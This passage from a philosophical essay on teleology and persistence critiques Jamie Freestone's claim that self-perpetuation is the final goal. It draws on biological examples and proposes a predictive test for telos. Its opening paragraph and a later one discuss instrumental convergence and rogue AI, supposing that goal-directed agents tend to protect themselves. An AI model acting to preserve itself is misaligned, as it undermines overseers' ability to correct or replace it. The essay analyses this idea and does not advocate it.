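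When the connection exists, instrumental convergence adds to an explanation based on past selection by predicting that an agent could protect itself even if selection had never rewarded it for surviving. The agent must have a lasting goal and be able to plan, but what the goal is hardly matters. An agent that collects stamps and one that cures diseases would both tend to protect themselves, so knowing what each was for would help little in predicting which design would last. Self-protection also directly helps only the individual agent, and the agent's design might still disappear if nobody built another.

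### Is self-perpetuation the only goal?

Jamie Freestone thinks that other goals exist only because they help things survive, whereas writers on instrumental convergence treat survival as a means to other goals. He reasons that a thing that fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, and then can't pursue any goal. He concludes that self-perpetuation is the final goal, or perhaps the only one, although he doubts that anything in nature has goals in the full sense.

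He illustrates this with a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria constantly release a signalling molecule. When enough of them crowd together, the molecule builds up enough to switch on the genes for producing light. The glow hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid supplies the bacteria with sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backwards to treat the bacteria's survival as a by-product of their glowing.

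He is probably right about the bacteria, but his general conclusion doesn't follow. Needing to meet a condition to reach a goal doesn't make that condition the agent's goal. A woman driving to a wedding needs fuel, but having fuel isn't the purpose of her trip. Some agents don't even need to survive to reach their goals. A homing torpedo reaches its goal by blowing itself up, and the design persists because navies buy more torpedoes.

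Freestone himself mentions some awkward cases, such as predators that hunt their prey so heavily that their own numbers collapse, and parasites so virulent that they wipe out both their hosts and themselves. He could answer that such things tend to disappear. That is true, but it repeats the claim that things which fail to keep going don't keep going, which he admits is a tautology. If everything that lasts has the same goal, naming that goal can't explain why some designs last and others don't. Things can also last without pursuing any goal, as a diamond does, and it can outlast any bacterium.

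Freestone also suggests that people are safe from rogue AI as long as a system's tasks have no connection to its survival, though he adds that a system could still do great harm by failing to preserve itself. But people already keep and copy the systems that do their tasks best, so a system's survival already depends partly on its tasks. A scheduling program can last for years this way without doing anything to protect itself, as a hammer can.

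### What a telos would have to predict

A telos could help explain which designs persist if it let researchers predict something they couldn't predict from measured fitness and known mechanisms. Someone who knew everything about a design, and how well it would reproduce in every environment, could predict its persistence without a telos, but nobody knows that much about even a simple bacterium. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to identify the telos before they saw which designs survived.

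Assuming a telos could most clearly help predict which agents persist when they face new conditions. Suppose two strains of bacteria grow equally fast in the laboratory, and researchers disable the main pathway each uses to digest sugar. One team predicts what will happen from the known mechanisms and past growth rates. A second team has the same information but also assumes that the parts of one strain work together to keep the cell going, because earlier tests showed them compensating for other kinds of damage. The second team should expect that strain to find another way to feed itself, perhaps through a pathway nobody has described, and to outlast the other strain.

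*Mind Everywhere*, by Michael Levin and David Resnik, already judges talk of goals partly by whether it leads to the discovery of new capabilities. The test proposed here is stricter, because the new capability would also have to affect which strain survives, and the second team would have to predict better across many such experiments. Even then, the cell's chemistry would cause its survival, and the telos would be a way to predict what the chemistry could do before anyone had worked it out. If the two teams did equally well, biologists could leave the telos out of the explanation without losing anything.
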